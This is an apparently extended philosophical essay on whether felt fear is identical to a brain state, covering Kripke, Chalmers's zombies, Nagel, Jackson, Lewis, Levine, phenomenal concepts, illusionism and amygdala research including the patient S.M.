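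Kripke held that "heat" and "molecular motion" are also rigid, so heat could not have been anything else. Identity theorists had relied on such scientific examples to show that an identity could be contingent, and Kripke remarked that many philosophers "feel damned lucky" to have them. If he was right, the examples show instead that discovering a necessary truth can require experiment. This helps the identity theorist, because the peasant who knows nothing of neurons is no longer even a prima facie problem. But the theorist can no longer use Smart's reply about stone, because if felt fear is N, then N could not have occurred without felt fear.

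### Heat and pain

Kripke's example was the identification of pain with the stimulation of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre about which he admitted knowing almost nothing. He meant the argument to work for any physical state. It goes as follows:

1. "Pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" are rigid, so if pain is C-fibre stimulation, it is necessarily so.
2. It seems possible for C-fibre stimulation to occur without pain, and for pain to occur without C-fibre stimulation.
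3. If either is really possible, pain is not C-fibre stimulation.
4. An identity theorist must therefore show that the appearance of possibility is an illusion.
5. We can show this for heat and molecular motion, but the same explanation does not work for pain.

Molecular motion without heat also seems possible. According to Kripke, this is because we pick out heat by a sensation it produces in us, and heat need not have produced that sensation. The earth might have had inhabitants with different nerves, who felt nothing like it near a fire and perhaps felt it near something else. That is possible, but we misdescribe it when we call it molecular motion without heat. The fire would still be hot, as it would be if nobody were there to feel it.

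To treat pain in the same way, we would have to say that we are really imagining C-fibre stimulation that nobody feels as pain. But if nobody feels any pain, there isn't any, so we have imagined C-fibre stimulation without pain, which an identity theorist has to call impossible. The two cases differ because a person feels heat through sensation S, while no further sensation comes between her and her pain.

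Kripke also made the point with a story about the creation. To make heat, God only had to set molecules moving. Making creatures that *feel* this motion as heat was a separate task. If pain is C-fibre stimulation, then to make pain God likewise only had to stimulate C-fibres. Yet it seems that he also had to let the creatures feel the stimulation as pain, "and not as a tickle, or as warmth, or as nothing". If he had that choice, pain and C-fibre stimulation are distinct.

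Kripke did not claim to have proved that no other explanation exists. In a 1971 passage that Polger quotes, he wrote that giving one would take a "deeper and subtler" argument than he could fathom.

Retreating to token identity, the claim that the walker's particular feeling at noon on Tuesday and a particular brain event are one event, leaves much the same difficulty. Kripke thought that the feeling could not have existed without being a feeling, and that the brain event could not have existed without its particular configuration of cells.

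Lewis and Armstrong held that a brain state counts as pain because of its causal role, which it might have lacked. Kripke found this "self-evidently absurd", since it implies that the very pain he was feeling could have existed without being a mental state. A defender of causal roles can reply that "pain" is not rigid. Soames (2015), in *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity*, sketches a view on which "pain" picks out whatever internal state detects injury in an organism and makes it protect itself. Evolution might have given that role to other fibres, and "pain" would then have picked out their stimulation. Lewis's example "unlocked" is not rigid for the same reason.

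Soames doubts that pain is nothing more than a state that detects injury and makes us react to it. He imagines a being that detects injury through something like pleasant music, which is louder for worse wounds, and that otherwise reacts as we do. He is not confident that this being feels pain, and he concludes only that Kripke's arguments are inconclusive.

### Fear, felt and unfelt

If we replace pain and C-fibres with fear and N, the result depends on what "fear" means. People often use the word for a state that detects danger and readies the body to deal with it. Suppose a driver swerves round a falling branch and notices only afterwards that her hands are shaking. We would naturally say that the branch frightened her before she felt anything. As with heat, we pick out fear in this sense partly by a feeling it usually causes, and it can occur without that feeling. When we seem to imagine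 N without fear, we may really be imagining N without the feeling, which an identity theorist can accept as possible. Kripke's argument therefore gives no reason to deny that the threat reaction is a brain state.

*Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* objects that Kripke, in comparing heat with pain, used the two words unevenly. English has separate expressions for heat and the sensation of heat, whereas "pain" ordinarily names the sensation. "Fear" can name either the feeling or the state underlying it, and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux later urged his colleagues to keep the word for the feeling.

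If "fear" means felt fear, the explanation fails as it did for pain, because N without the feeling is N without felt fear. Kripke needs only the claim that whatever feels *exactly* like felt fear is felt fear, which is hard to dispute. Marañón's adrenalin subjects, who felt "as if afraid" but were calm, are not a counterexample, because they could tell the difference.

An identity theorist can therefore accept all of Kripke's account of heat and apply it to defensive states. This does little to help anyone who agrees with Place or Feigl, who were trying to say what the experience is. Anyone who holds their view has to claim that N without felt fear is impossible, and needs some other explanation of why it seems possible.

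### Three attempts to explain the appearance away

Smart tried to separate having a mental state from being aware of it. In his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes cycling to the university and realising that he has crossed a bridge, followed a twisty path and avoided the traffic without remembering any of it. He had perceived these things but was not aware of perceiving them. He thought that full consciousness is this awareness of one's own awareness, which he explained, as Armstrong had, as the brain's perception of its own states. A person could then be aware of a damaged tooth, and be agitated by it, without being aware of her awareness. So Smart could say that the brain process might exist without being felt as pain.

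The walker might similarly keep a nervous watch on the trees for ten minutes while thinking about supper. But on Smart's account her *felt* fear is now N together with the brain's perception of N, and Kripke can ask whether that larger process could occur with no feeling. Smart would say it could not, because he thought even a robot aware of its own awareness would be conscious. He may be right, but that does not explain why it seems possible for the process to occur without feeling.

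Smart also called the connection between sensations and brain processes "half contingent". A complete description of the brain process, with its causes and effects, would imply the person's report of her experience. But the report does not imply the description, because it is topic-neutral and too abstract to imply anything about neurons. Half contingency makes sense if "fear" works like a description that different states could satisfy, as Lewis supposed, but not if the identity is between two rigid designators, since such an identity holds necessarily or not at all.

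Soames objects to Kripke's account of heat. He denies that we first notice a sensation and then define heat as its unknown cause. If someone asks him what he means by "heat", he moves closer to the fire and says "that". His dog Lilly could not have existed without being an animal, yet we can conceive of her not being one, and we need not be imagining a robot that looks like her. He argues that we find such things conceivable because only evidence can rule them out, even though some of them were never possible. An identity theorist can say the same of N without felt fear, and Kripke then has no contrast between heat and pain to argue from.

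The American philosopher Christopher Hill gave a psychological explanation of why we can imagine N without fear, most fully in his 1997 paper *Imaginability, Conceivability, Possibility, and the Mind-Body Problem*. He took up Thomas Nagel's suggestion that we imagine feelings and brain states in different ways. To imagine N, we picture something we might see, such as cells lighting up on a screen. To imagine fear, we put ourselves into a state a little like being afraid. These two acts are independent, so we could always do the first without the second, even if N were fear. Hill concluded that being able to imagine N without fear is no evidence that they are distinct.

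Hill's reply is the most useful of the three because it explains why the feeling and the brain state seem separable, as Kripke demanded, without relying on his explanation for heat. We could imagine the two apart just as easily if dualism were true, so the reply removes an objection to the identity theory but doesn't support it. Later physicalists developed the reply into an account of phenomenal concepts, the concepts of an experience that a person gets by having it.

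### A duplicate who feels nothing

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers asked readers to conceive of a creature identical to him particle for particle, in an identical environment, but with no conscious experience. Philosophers call such a creature a zombie. Unlike the zombies of films, it talks and behaves exactly as he does. The walker's zombie twin has N, so she backs away from the bear with her heart pounding and later tells her friends how frightened she was, but she never feels anything.

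Chalmers thought that our laws of nature probably rule out zombies, and asked whether they could have existed under different laws. He later set out the reasoning in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*. Let P be the complete microphysical truth about the world, and let Q be the truth that the walker feels afraid.

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If that is conceivable, it is possible.
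3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Kripke mainly attacked type identity, but this argument threatens every form of physicalism, including the functionalism that replaced it. Restricting the identity to human beings, as Kim did, does not help, because the twin is human in every physical respect. The argument would also work with a twin who was physically the same as the walker but felt something slightly different.

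The third premise is the least controversial. A physicalist thinks that the physical facts fix all the others. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers argued that this is true of nearly everything, but not of consciousness. Even when the meaning of a word like "heat" involves our sensations, he thought, we can explain everything about heat except the sensations themselves.

Lewis would deny the first premise. If felt fear is by definition the state with a certain causal role, a twin whose state has the same role is afraid, and calling her a zombie is a contradiction. Smart's encyclopedia entry cites Robert Kirk for a similar conclusion, that a supposed zombie with all our neural and behavioural properties would be conscious. In *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, Chalmers calls people who hold this view type-A materialists. He admits that a claim about what is conceivable is easy to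 deny, and notes that the zombie is only one of five arguments he gave for thinking that consciousness does not follow from the physical facts by reasoning alone. The denial depends on the causal definition of felt fear, which looks weakest here, since most people seem to understand what it would be for the twin to feel nothing.

Most of the dispute has been about the second premise, that whatever is conceivable is possible. Conceivability in the ordinary sense is a poor guide to possibility, because a student may see nothing wrong with a false piece of arithmetic. Chalmers therefore meant *ideal* conceivability, which a hypothesis has only if no amount of good reasoning could rule it out.

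Kripke's discoveries suggest a better objection. Reasoning alone cannot rule out that water is something other than H2O, yet this is impossible. Chalmers replied that when we conceive of it, we conceive of a possible world whose rivers and lakes contain a different clear, drinkable liquid. If we learned that this was our own world, we would rightly say that water is not H2O. Since our water is H2O, we should describe the imagined world as one without water. So the mistake is in how we describe the world, and all of Kripke's examples follow this pattern. Chalmers saw no room for such a mistake with felt fear, because a world in which nothing feels like fear is a world without felt fear.

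Chalmers left one way to resist his argument. We know mass and charge by what they do, so the world without experience that we conceive may contain only things that behave like mass and charge. Real mass and charge might have an inner nature that guarantees experience. Chalmers called this view panprotopsychism and was unsure whether it counts as materialism. It resembles Feigl's view that physics leaves open what things are like in themselves.

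Hill and Brian McLaughlin rejected the second premise. They are what Chalmers calls type-B materialists, who agree that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. Chalmers answered that they need a "strong necessity", a truth that holds in every possible world even though we can conceive, without misdescribing anything, of a world where it fails. He argued that neither Kripke's cases nor any others give us reason to believe in such truths. This is a fair complaint about the appeal to water and heat, which type-B materialists had often relied on. It has less force against Hill, who expects experience to be a unique case because we have two unconnected ways of thinking about one state.

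Polger goes further and doubts that identity theorists owe anyone an explanation. Since Kripke, they have claimed that the identity is necessary, so an opponent who simply asserts that N could occur without the feeling begs the question. Gozzano and Hill, in *New Perspectives on Type Identity*, add that identities, being necessary if true, bring a chain of explanations to an end. But identity theorists also beg the question if they dismiss zombies on the ground that fear is N. They need independent support for the identity, and the best available is the argument from causes.

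The zombie case sharpens that argument. If physical causes are enough to make the zombie describe a terror she never felt, they are enough to make the walker say the same words. Chalmers devoted a chapter to this problem.

Type-B materialists avoid the problem, but they have to concede to Chalmers that someone who knew every physical fact about N could not work out from those facts alone that the walker was afraid, even though on their view N is her fear.

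## Nagel, Jackson and Levine, from 1974: what a physiological account of fear leaves out

By the time type-B materialists conceded that no one could learn from the physical facts how the walker feels, opponents of physicalism had been arguing this for twenty years. Some of these opponents thought it refuted physicalism. Whether it does depends on what a physical account of fear is said to leave out.

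When the walker sees the bear, signals from her eyes reach the cortex and the amygdala. The amygdala acts on the hypothalamus and on the periaqueductal grey, a part of the midbrain that organises freezing and flight. Her heart may slow briefly while she stands still. Then sympathetic nerves speed it up, perhaps from 70 beats a minute to 130, and her adrenal glands release adrenaline. Her pupils widen, her palms sweat, and her liver releases glucose. Some minutes later, the level of the hormone cortisol in her blood rises. Meanwhile the insula, a fold of the cortex, registers the pounding in her chest.

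A physiologist could extend this account to every cell, and a critic could still object that it leaves out the fear. The critic might mean any of these:

- The account does not *convey* the feeling. Someone who had never been afraid could read it and not know what fear is like.
- The account does not *explain* the feeling. It gives no reason why this activity should feel like terror and not like joy, or like nothing.
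- The account does not *mention* the feeling. Fear has a real property, the way it feels, that appears nowhere in it.

A critic can claim that a physiological account of fear fails to mention the feeling, to convey it or to explain it, but only the first claim contradicts physicalism. A chemist's inventory that lists sodium chloride lists salt, whether or not the reader knows they are the same. Likewise, if felt fear is the brain pattern N, an account that mentions N mentions felt fear. So a critic who starts from a failure to convey or explain the feeling needs a further argument to show that something is missing.

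### Nagel: the bat's point of view

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the classic statement of the complaint that a physiological account does not convey what an experience is like. In *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), he held that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. Most bats find their way by shrieking and listening for the echoes, and none of our senses works like that. Nagel tried imagining that he had webbing on his arms, caught insects in his mouth and spent the day hanging upside down in an attic. This told him only what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

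Nagel accepted that bats feel some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust, but he thought that each of these experiences also has a specific character that we cannot conceive. On this view, we may be right that a bat is in the general kind of state we call fear without knowing how that state feels. One person can often correctly say how another feels, but only because they are similar enough for one to take up the other's point of view.

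This bears on Place's comparison with lightning. Nagel argued that a Martian scientist who could not see might still understand lightning, because there is more to lightning than how it looks to us. Physicists understand it better by ignoring how it looks. But an experience seems to be just how things are from some point of view, so a scientist who ignores the bat's point of view gets further from understanding its fear.

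Even so, Nagel thought it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism is false. He thought we do not yet understand how it could be true, and he compared our position to that of an early Greek philosopher who is told that matter is energy. The statement is true, but the philosopher lacks the concepts to understand how.

Physicalists often answer that a description of a state need not put the reader in that state, just as an account of digestion need not digest anything. This is true, but Nagel's complaint was that the reader does not understand the feeling, which a reader might do without being afraid. A better answer is that whether a description conveys a feeling depends heavily on what its readers have felt. A novelist can convey fear with two lines about a noise on the stairs because her readers have been frightened before, not because she lists properties of fear that the physiologist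 missed. We therefore cannot infer that a physiological account omits something from its failure to convey fear.

Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from points of view. When the walker thinks "I am afraid", most philosophers think she is expressing, in the first person, the impersonal fact that this woman is afraid at noon on Tuesday. DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, explore the view that there is also an irreducibly first-personal fact, which holds from her point of view but not from her companion's. On this view, a dualist who added felt properties to a list of what exists would omit this fact too, because the list would still be impersonal.

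On this proposal, if the walker is afraid and her companion is calm, reality includes both "I am afraid" and "I am not afraid". DeBrota and List argue that first-personal facts are therefore in tension with the usual picture of one coherent world whose facts hold absolutely. They consider three ways to change the picture. Facts might hold only relative to a subject, reality might not fit together into a coherent whole, or each subject might have a world of her own. The usual view requires none of these changes. A lost walker can learn something from "I am here" that she can't learn from any map, yet few people think geographers have overlooked a special fact of hereness.

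### Jackson: the physiologist who has never been afraid

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson argued directly that physical accounts leave something out. In *The Qualia Problem* (1982), he called himself a "qualia freak". Qualia are the felt properties of experience. He found it obvious that nothing physical captures the smell of a rose, but many people did not, so he looked for an argument whose premises they would accept.

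Jackson began with Fred, who can sort a batch of ripe tomatoes into two groups that look the same colour to everyone else. If someone shuffles the tomatoes while Fred is blindfolded, he sorts them into the same groups again once the blindfold is off. Fred sees two colours where we see one, and physiologists find that his visual system separates two bands of red light as sharply as ours separates yellow from blue. We could learn everything about his eyes and brain and still wonder what the extra colour is like. If surgeons gave someone else Fred's visual system, people would say that we would finally know. Jackson concluded that we had not known everything about Fred before the operation.

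Jackson's better-known character is Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about colour vision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains that this includes all of completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and the functional roles of states. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something when she leaves the room and sees colours.

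Jackson held that the same argument works for bodily sensations and every other state with a felt character, so we can restate it for fear. Suppose a physiologist has never been afraid. A real case comes close, since a brain-damaged patient known as S.M. reports almost no fear of outside threats. The physiologist knows every physical fact about fear. She can predict from a complete record of the walker's brain that the walker will say "I was terrified". Then she walks in the forest and meets the bear herself.

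1. Before she met the bear, the physiologist knew every physical fact about fear.
2. When she met the bear, she learned a fact about fear, namely what it is like.
3. So there is a fact about fear that is not a physical fact.

If the argument is sound, physicalism is false. But fear suits it less well than colour does. Mary has seen only black, white and grey, and she cannot construct red in imagination from those. The physiologist has probably run for a train and felt her heart pound, missed a step and felt her stomach drop, and wanted badly to leave a room. If James was right that fear is the feeling of such bodily changes, she might be able to imagine fear by combining these feelings. Jackson's defender can suppose that she has never had them either. The argument then works as well as it does for Mary, but it concerns those simpler sensations rather than anything specific to fear.

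### Learning an ability

Laurence Nemirow replied in his 1979 dissertation that the physiologist had not learned any fact, and Lewis adopted this reply. Lewis thought a physicalist could not admit a special kind of information that physical science overlooks, because there would then be possibilities that differed despite being alike in every physical respect. He wrote that this "would be defeat".

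Lewis's example was Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread. Nobody knows what it tastes like without having tasted it or had the same experience in some other way. Lewis held that people who taste it gain the abilities to recognise the taste, to imagine it, and to predict their own behaviour by imagining it, such as whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis 1988) added the ability to remember the experience. On this account, once the physiologist has felt fear, she can recognise it when it returns and imagine how she would feel if she heard a growl behind her. Reading could not have given her these abilities, just as it cannot teach people to ride a bicycle.

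Lewis illustrated this with an imaginary machine. One part stores information and reasons with it. Another part makes a template of any pattern shown to it and uses the template to recognise that pattern later. The machine could hold a full description of a pattern and still have no template for it, because nothing in its design turns descriptions into templates. When someone shows it the pattern, it gains the ability to recognise the pattern but no new information. Lewis suggested that we may be rather like this machine.

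The machine is a good answer to anyone who thinks a physical creature with complete information would need no experience. But knowing what fear is like may not be only an ability. While the physiologist stands in front of the bear and attends to her terror, she seems to know what it is like, even if she will never be able to remember or imagine it. The philosopher Earl Conee raised a difficulty of this kind in 1994.

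*Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* argues that Lewis's reply does not settle whether the physiologist learned a fact, even if he is right about the abilities. People often gain an ability by learning a fact. For example, someone who learns that the station is behind the church becomes able to find it. The physiologist may likewise be able to recognise fear because she has learned a fact about how it feels, so showing that she gained an ability does not show that she learned no fact. This seems right. Lewis gives physicalists a consistent description of what happened to her, but he does not show that it is true.

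### Levine: why should it feel like that?

In *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), the American philosopher Joseph Levine agreed with Kripke that "pain is the firing of C-fibres" differs from "heat is the motion of molecules". But he thought the difference was in how much each statement explains, and that it did not show that the statement about pain is false.

The motion of molecules explains how heat makes mercury expand and some gases rise. People knew heat by such effects before scientists discovered what it is, so once we understand how moving molecules produce them, nothing about heat remains unexplained. The firing of C-fibres explains some of pain's effects in the same way. A pin excites nerve endings, these excite the C-fibres, and the C-fibres set off movements that pull the hand away. But we also know pain by how it feels, and nothing about C-fibres explains why their firing should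 feel that way rather than some other way. Levine wrote that identifying pain with C-fibre firing makes the feeling of pain "merely a brute fact".

In *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, Levine used water to make a similar contrast. A chemist who knows how H2O molecules move and attract one another can show why water boils when it does. If fear is N, a neuroscientist might likewise show why the walker's heart races and why she backs away. But nothing in N would explain why it feels like terror rather than hilarity. Levine called this the explanatory gap.

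Levine considered the objection that some facts have no explanation, and that N's feeling like fear may be one of them. Physicists do not derive the gravitational constant from anything more basic, and Levine accepted it as a given. He replied that the constant belongs to fundamental physics, whereas only highly organised physical systems have feelings. Materialists expect more basic facts to explain what happens in such systems, so an unexplained fact about them is a problem for materialism. Smart had made much the same complaint against dualists.

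The gap also explains why Kripke could easily imagine C-fibres firing without pain. Levine recalled that John Locke, in the seventeenth century, thought God had attached sensations to physical processes arbitrarily and could have attached them differently. When we see no reason why two things go together, we can imagine them apart, even if they are really the same thing. Levine therefore denied that his argument showed materialism to be false.

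The explanatory gap creates a serious difficulty for *type* identity. Suppose felt fear is a physical kind, and everyone we can question is in brain state N when afraid. The octopus has no N. It lacks felt fear if fear is N, but it may well have it if fear is a broader physical kind that includes both N and some state of the octopus. Everything we can observe in human beings fits both hypotheses. If we knew which features of N make it feel like fear, we could look for those features in the octopus. Levine argued that without that knowledge, such an identity may be true but impossible to establish. He thought functionalists were no better off, since they would have to say how similar a creature's organisation must be to ours.

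Papineau gives a more radical answer. According to Closer To Truth's *Papineau's Mind-Brain Identity*, he thinks our concepts of experiences are too vague to pick out exactly one of the candidate physical properties, so there is no hidden fact for scientists to miss. This removes Levine's worry about unknowable facts but weakens type identity, because if nothing determines whether "fear" refers to N or to a broader state, it is hard to say which physical kind fear is.

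### Does an identity need an explanation?

In 1999 Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker challenged Levine's contrast by denying that we can deduce even the facts about water from microphysics. Polger points out in *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction* that this matters because some arguments against physicalism rely on a contrast between consciousness and cases like water. Block and Stalnaker held that scientists accept "water is H2O" because it belongs to the best overall account of the evidence, and could identify an experience with a brain state on the same grounds.

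They also held that it makes no sense to ask why an identity is true. Papineau (2010) makes the same point in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?* with the example of Mark Twain, the pen name of Samuel Clemens. Someone who discovers that Twain was Clemens can ask why he had two names, but not why Twain was Clemens. We also cannot deduce "today is Tuesday" from the laws and facts of physics, but nobody thinks this leaves a mystery about Tuesday. If fear is N, there is no process by which N gives rise to fear, and asking for one is confused.

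Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, replied that physical explanations do require such a deduction. On their view, someone who understood the word "water" and knew enough about the world could work out, without a definition of "water", that the stuff in the rivers and lakes is H2O, and therefore that water is H2O. But if nobody could work out from the physical facts that N is fear, we would have to accept the identity as a basic addition to the theory, much like a basic law of nature.

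Philosophers who demand that we deduce identities are right that nobody can defend a doubtful identity merely by saying that identities need no explanation. But Papineau has a good answer to their demand. Once we know that water is H2O, we can use the behaviour of H2O molecules to explain why water expands when it freezes, and the explanation is just as good whether we deduced the identity or inferred it from evidence. Likewise, if the argument from causes gives us good reason to think that fear is a physical state, we do not also have to deduce the feeling from a description of neurons.

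Papineau also thinks that when we ask why N should feel like terror, we are still picturing N and the terror as two things, one of which produces the other. The question seems urgent, in his view, because we have not really accepted the identity. This may be true of many people, but it does not explain why we resist this identity so stubbornly when we accept others.

### Two concepts of one state

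Since the 1990s many physicalists have explained this resistance by the nature of phenomenal concepts, which people get from having the relevant experience. Brian Loar set out the leading version in his 1990 paper "Phenomenal States". *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (Chalmers 2006) introduces it with the example of a person who learns to recognise a certain kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany. She and a botanist have different concepts of the same kind of plant.

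Loar thought that people recognise their own experiences in much the same way. The person picks out the cactus by how it looks to her, which is not part of what the cactus is, but she picks out fear by how it feels, and that feeling is what her concept refers to. Loar's proposal answers Black's objection to Smart, that we must pick out fear by a property other than N, because on his account we pick it out by N itself, without knowing it as N.

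This suggests that the physiologist does learn something when she meets the bear, but about a state she already knew under another concept. She would be like the visitor who knew about the professor's hiccups but not the dean's, and her new knowledge need not concern a new feature of the world. We would also expect Levine's gap, because reasoning with the physiologist's concept of N would never supply the concept that people get from being afraid.

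Papineau's version in *Thinking About Consciousness* (2002) compares a phenomenal concept to a pair of quotation marks with the experience itself inside them. Closer To Truth describes how he uses this idea to explain why we resist identities such as "fear is N". Thinking about the taste of chocolate can make the mouth water, and thinking about a pain can make us wince. Similarly, the word "fear" may stir a faint copy of the feeling, but "N" does not, so we conclude that N leaves the feeling out. Papineau calls this the antipathetic fallacy, because we wrongly deny feeling to a part of nature that has it.

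Pär Sundström objected that Papineau's explanation predicts resistance to statements that people readily accept. In "fear is the emotion discussed in chapter two", the first word may stir a trace of fear and the rest does not, but nobody finds the statement hard to believe. Papineau replied that readers may sometimes imagine the feeling as they think about the second half, though he admitted that Sundström had a point. François Kammerer later devised cases to which this reply was meant not to apply.

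### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers argues that no theory of phenomenal concepts can do what physicalists want. Physicalists say that human beings have the special psychological features such a theory describes, that these features explain why we find a gap, and that the physical facts explain the features. Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of the walker's zombie twin as lacking those features.

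If we can, then the physical facts do not explain C any better than they explain felt fear, and the gap reappears in the theory of phenomenal concepts. If we cannot, the twin has the same special concepts as the walker, but Chalmers denies that a zombie is in our position. When a zombie physiologist meets the bear, she becomes able to classify her state and to think "I am in this state now". She does not find out what fear is like, because for her it is not like anything. So C does not explain what the real physiologist learned.

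Katalin Balog had suggested that a zombie who talks about her "experiences" is referring to her brain states, and that what she says about them is true. Chalmers replies by imagining two zombies arguing over whether felt experience exists, and he finds it plausible that the one who denies it is right. Murillo-Lara objects to a different step. If a creature needs all our psychological attributes to share our position with regard to consciousness, then a zombie, who lacks one kind of mental state that we have, cannot be used to test whether C explains that position.

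Physicalists can answer Chalmers best by claiming less for their theory of concepts. The features of our concepts explain why creatures like us would find a gap whether or not there was one. If brain state N is felt fear, that identity explains why our beliefs about the feeling are true. Chalmers replies that the theory then gives no grounds for accepting the identity. That is true, but the argument from causes was meant to supply those grounds. The theory of concepts is still useful if it shows that the gap is no evidence against the identity.

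Andrew Melnyk's recent defence of physicalism, in Melnyk and Sobrado (2025), *On the Problem of Consciousness*, separates these two tasks. He describes experiments in which trained volunteers report how a pain feels while researchers scan their brains. He says researchers have found no change in the feeling without a change in the brain, although they could have detected one. He grants that a dualist can accept this result, but thinks physicalism explains it more economically, which is essentially Smart's argument.

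When we attend to an experience, we get the impression that it could not be physical. Melnyk calls this the intuition of distinctness. In a 2025 book, he argues that no plausible account of how this impression arises would make it good evidence for dualism, though he expects the impression to persist. His argument avoids the difficulty that Sundström raised for Papineau, because it does not require him to say exactly what causes the impression. A dualist will answer that we know how fear feels by feeling it, and that this is better evidence than a mere impression.

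### Denying that anything is missing

Illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish hold that fear has no felt property for a physical account to leave out. They think we systematically misrepresent our own states as having such properties.

Tartaglia's *Conceptualising Physical Consciousness* defends a related view as a return to the 1950s. Place and Smart believed in sensations but not in special felt properties, and Place blamed belief in such properties on the phenomenological fallacy. Tartaglia thinks physicalists who follow Loar are mistaken to accept felt properties and try to show that they are physical, because centuries of dualism have shaped the concepts we use to think about experience. People once thought the sun was a god, and we gave up that belief but kept the concept of the sun. He thinks we can similarly keep our concepts of experiences and drop the felt properties.

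The philosopher Galen Strawson thinks illusionism is absurd, because to feel terrified is already to have the experience in question. An illusionist can answer that what we call feeling terrified includes a judgement about our own state, and that this judgement can be wrong. This answer is consistent, but the same account would fit the zombie physiologist, so the illusionist has to say that the real physiologist learned nothing that her zombie twin did not. People who have been badly frightened will find this hard to believe, as illusionists would predict.

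Jackson has moved close to this position. In *Conversation with Frank Jackson* (Sobrado 2025), he said that mental states are identical to brain states, and that a brain state counts as a given mental state because of its functional role. He now holds that what an experience is like depends on how it represents things as being. When a patient tells her doctor that a pain is moving down her arm, her experience represents something as moving, and she recognises that it does, but no pain is literally travelling. He thinks Mary could have calculated, in her room, the facts about colours that she later recognises by sight, so she gains a new way of knowing them. He admitted that he still feels the force of his old view and sometimes has to remind himself of the case against it.

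Jackson's examples are mostly about perception, and fear is harder to explain in the same way. If the walker's fear represents the bear as dangerous, so does the cold judgement that James thought would remain without any bodily feeling. Adding that fear also represents her pounding heart doesn't solve the problem, because a runner whose heart is already pounding can coolly judge that the dog ahead is dangerous, and so represent both things without being afraid. Jackson would have to say that fear represents danger in some special way. If he can specify that way only by saying that fear represents the bear *frighteningly*, his explanation relies on the feeling it is meant to explain.

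## Fear circuits and patients without an amygdala, from the 1980s

Philosophers who argued about whether fear is a brain state rarely said which brain state they meant, using "N" as a placeholder. From the 1980s, neuroscientists worked out in rats how the amygdala, a small part of the brain, learns about threats and produces defensive responses, and many people came to believe that the researchers had found fear itself. "Fear is activity in the amygdala" is a specific claim of type identity, so evidence can refute it.

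### A tone and a shock

In Pavlovian fear conditioning, named after the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, a rat hears a tone and gets a mild electric shock to the feet as the tone ends. After as little as one pairing, the tone alone makes the rat freeze, changes its heart rate, blood pressure and breathing, and triggers the release of stress hormones into its blood. The effect often lasts for the rest of the animal's life.

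Most of the behaviourists who developed the procedure did not use "fear" to mean that the rat felt anything. LeDoux (2014), in *Coming to terms with fear*, traces how they used the word. For John Watson, who conditioned a young boy, fear was a reflex. Later behaviourists used "fear" for the link between a threat and a defensive response, and then for a physiological state that supplied the link. O. Hobart Mowrer was an exception, and wrote in 1946 that consciously experienced fear must always be present as the cause of the behaviour. When LeDoux asked veterans of this research what they had meant by fear, four replied, and all four said they had not meant a conscious feeling.

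Joseph LeDoux, an American neuroscientist, took up the procedure after finishing his doctorate in the late 1970s. He wanted to trace an emotional reaction through a mammal's brain, from the sense organs to the muscles. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022), LeDoux recalls that a funder rejected his proposal because emotion was "not a neuroscientific topic", and that he got the money by presenting the project as a study of learning.

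LeDoux and a few others found that signals about the tone and the shock meet in the lateral nucleus, the amygdala's input region. Before training, the tone excites the cells there only weakly, whereas the shock excites them strongly. When the tone and shock occur together, the synapses that carry the tone grow stronger, and the cells make new proteins that stabilise the change. The next time the rat hears the tone, the lateral nucleus responds much more. Its activity spreads to the central nucleus, the output region, whose connections cause the freezing and the bodily changes. LeDoux argues that these events in cells and synapses are enough to explain what the rat does, without any feeling of fear in between. For this one simple reaction, researchers have traced much of the causal chain that the argument from causes relies on.

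Damage to the amygdala disrupts reactions to threats in people as well as animals, and brain scans show that the amygdala is active when people face threats. The "amygdala fear centre" turned up in novels, films, songs and cartoons, and on T-shirts and bottles of essential oil. LeDoux had argued since 1996 that the cortex produces conscious fear, but people introducing him at lectures often credited him with discovering how the amygdala makes feelings of fear. He accepts some of the blame for this misunderstanding because he had called the amygdala circuit "the fear system".

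Stated as a type identity, the popular claim is that felt fear is identical to the activity that a threat sets off in the amygdala. One clear case of either without the other would refute the claim.

### S.M. and the snakes

The first kind of case requires someone whose amygdala does not work. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition, severely damaged the amygdala on both sides of S.M.'s brain. She scores normally on tests of intelligence, memory, language and perception, but has great difficulty acquiring conditioned fear responses and recognising fear in other people's faces.

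*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes attempts to frighten S.M., who was 44 and had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders. In an exotic pet shop, she held a snake for more than three minutes, rubbed its scales, touched its flicking tongue and said "This is so cool!" Her fear rating never rose above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. She asked fifteen times whether she could touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept warning her that they might bite, and someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula.

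At Halloween the researchers took S.M. to a haunted house in an old sanatorium with five women she did not know. She led the way down the dark corridors. When actors dressed as monsters jumped out, the other women screamed, but S.M. laughed or tried to talk to the monsters, and she frightened one by poking it in the head. She rated her fear at 0 throughout and compared her excitement to riding a roller coaster. Ten frightening film clips also produced little or no fear, although other clips made her feel disgust, anger, sadness, happiness and surprise. She said most people would probably find the frightening films scary, so she understood what fear was and when to expect it.

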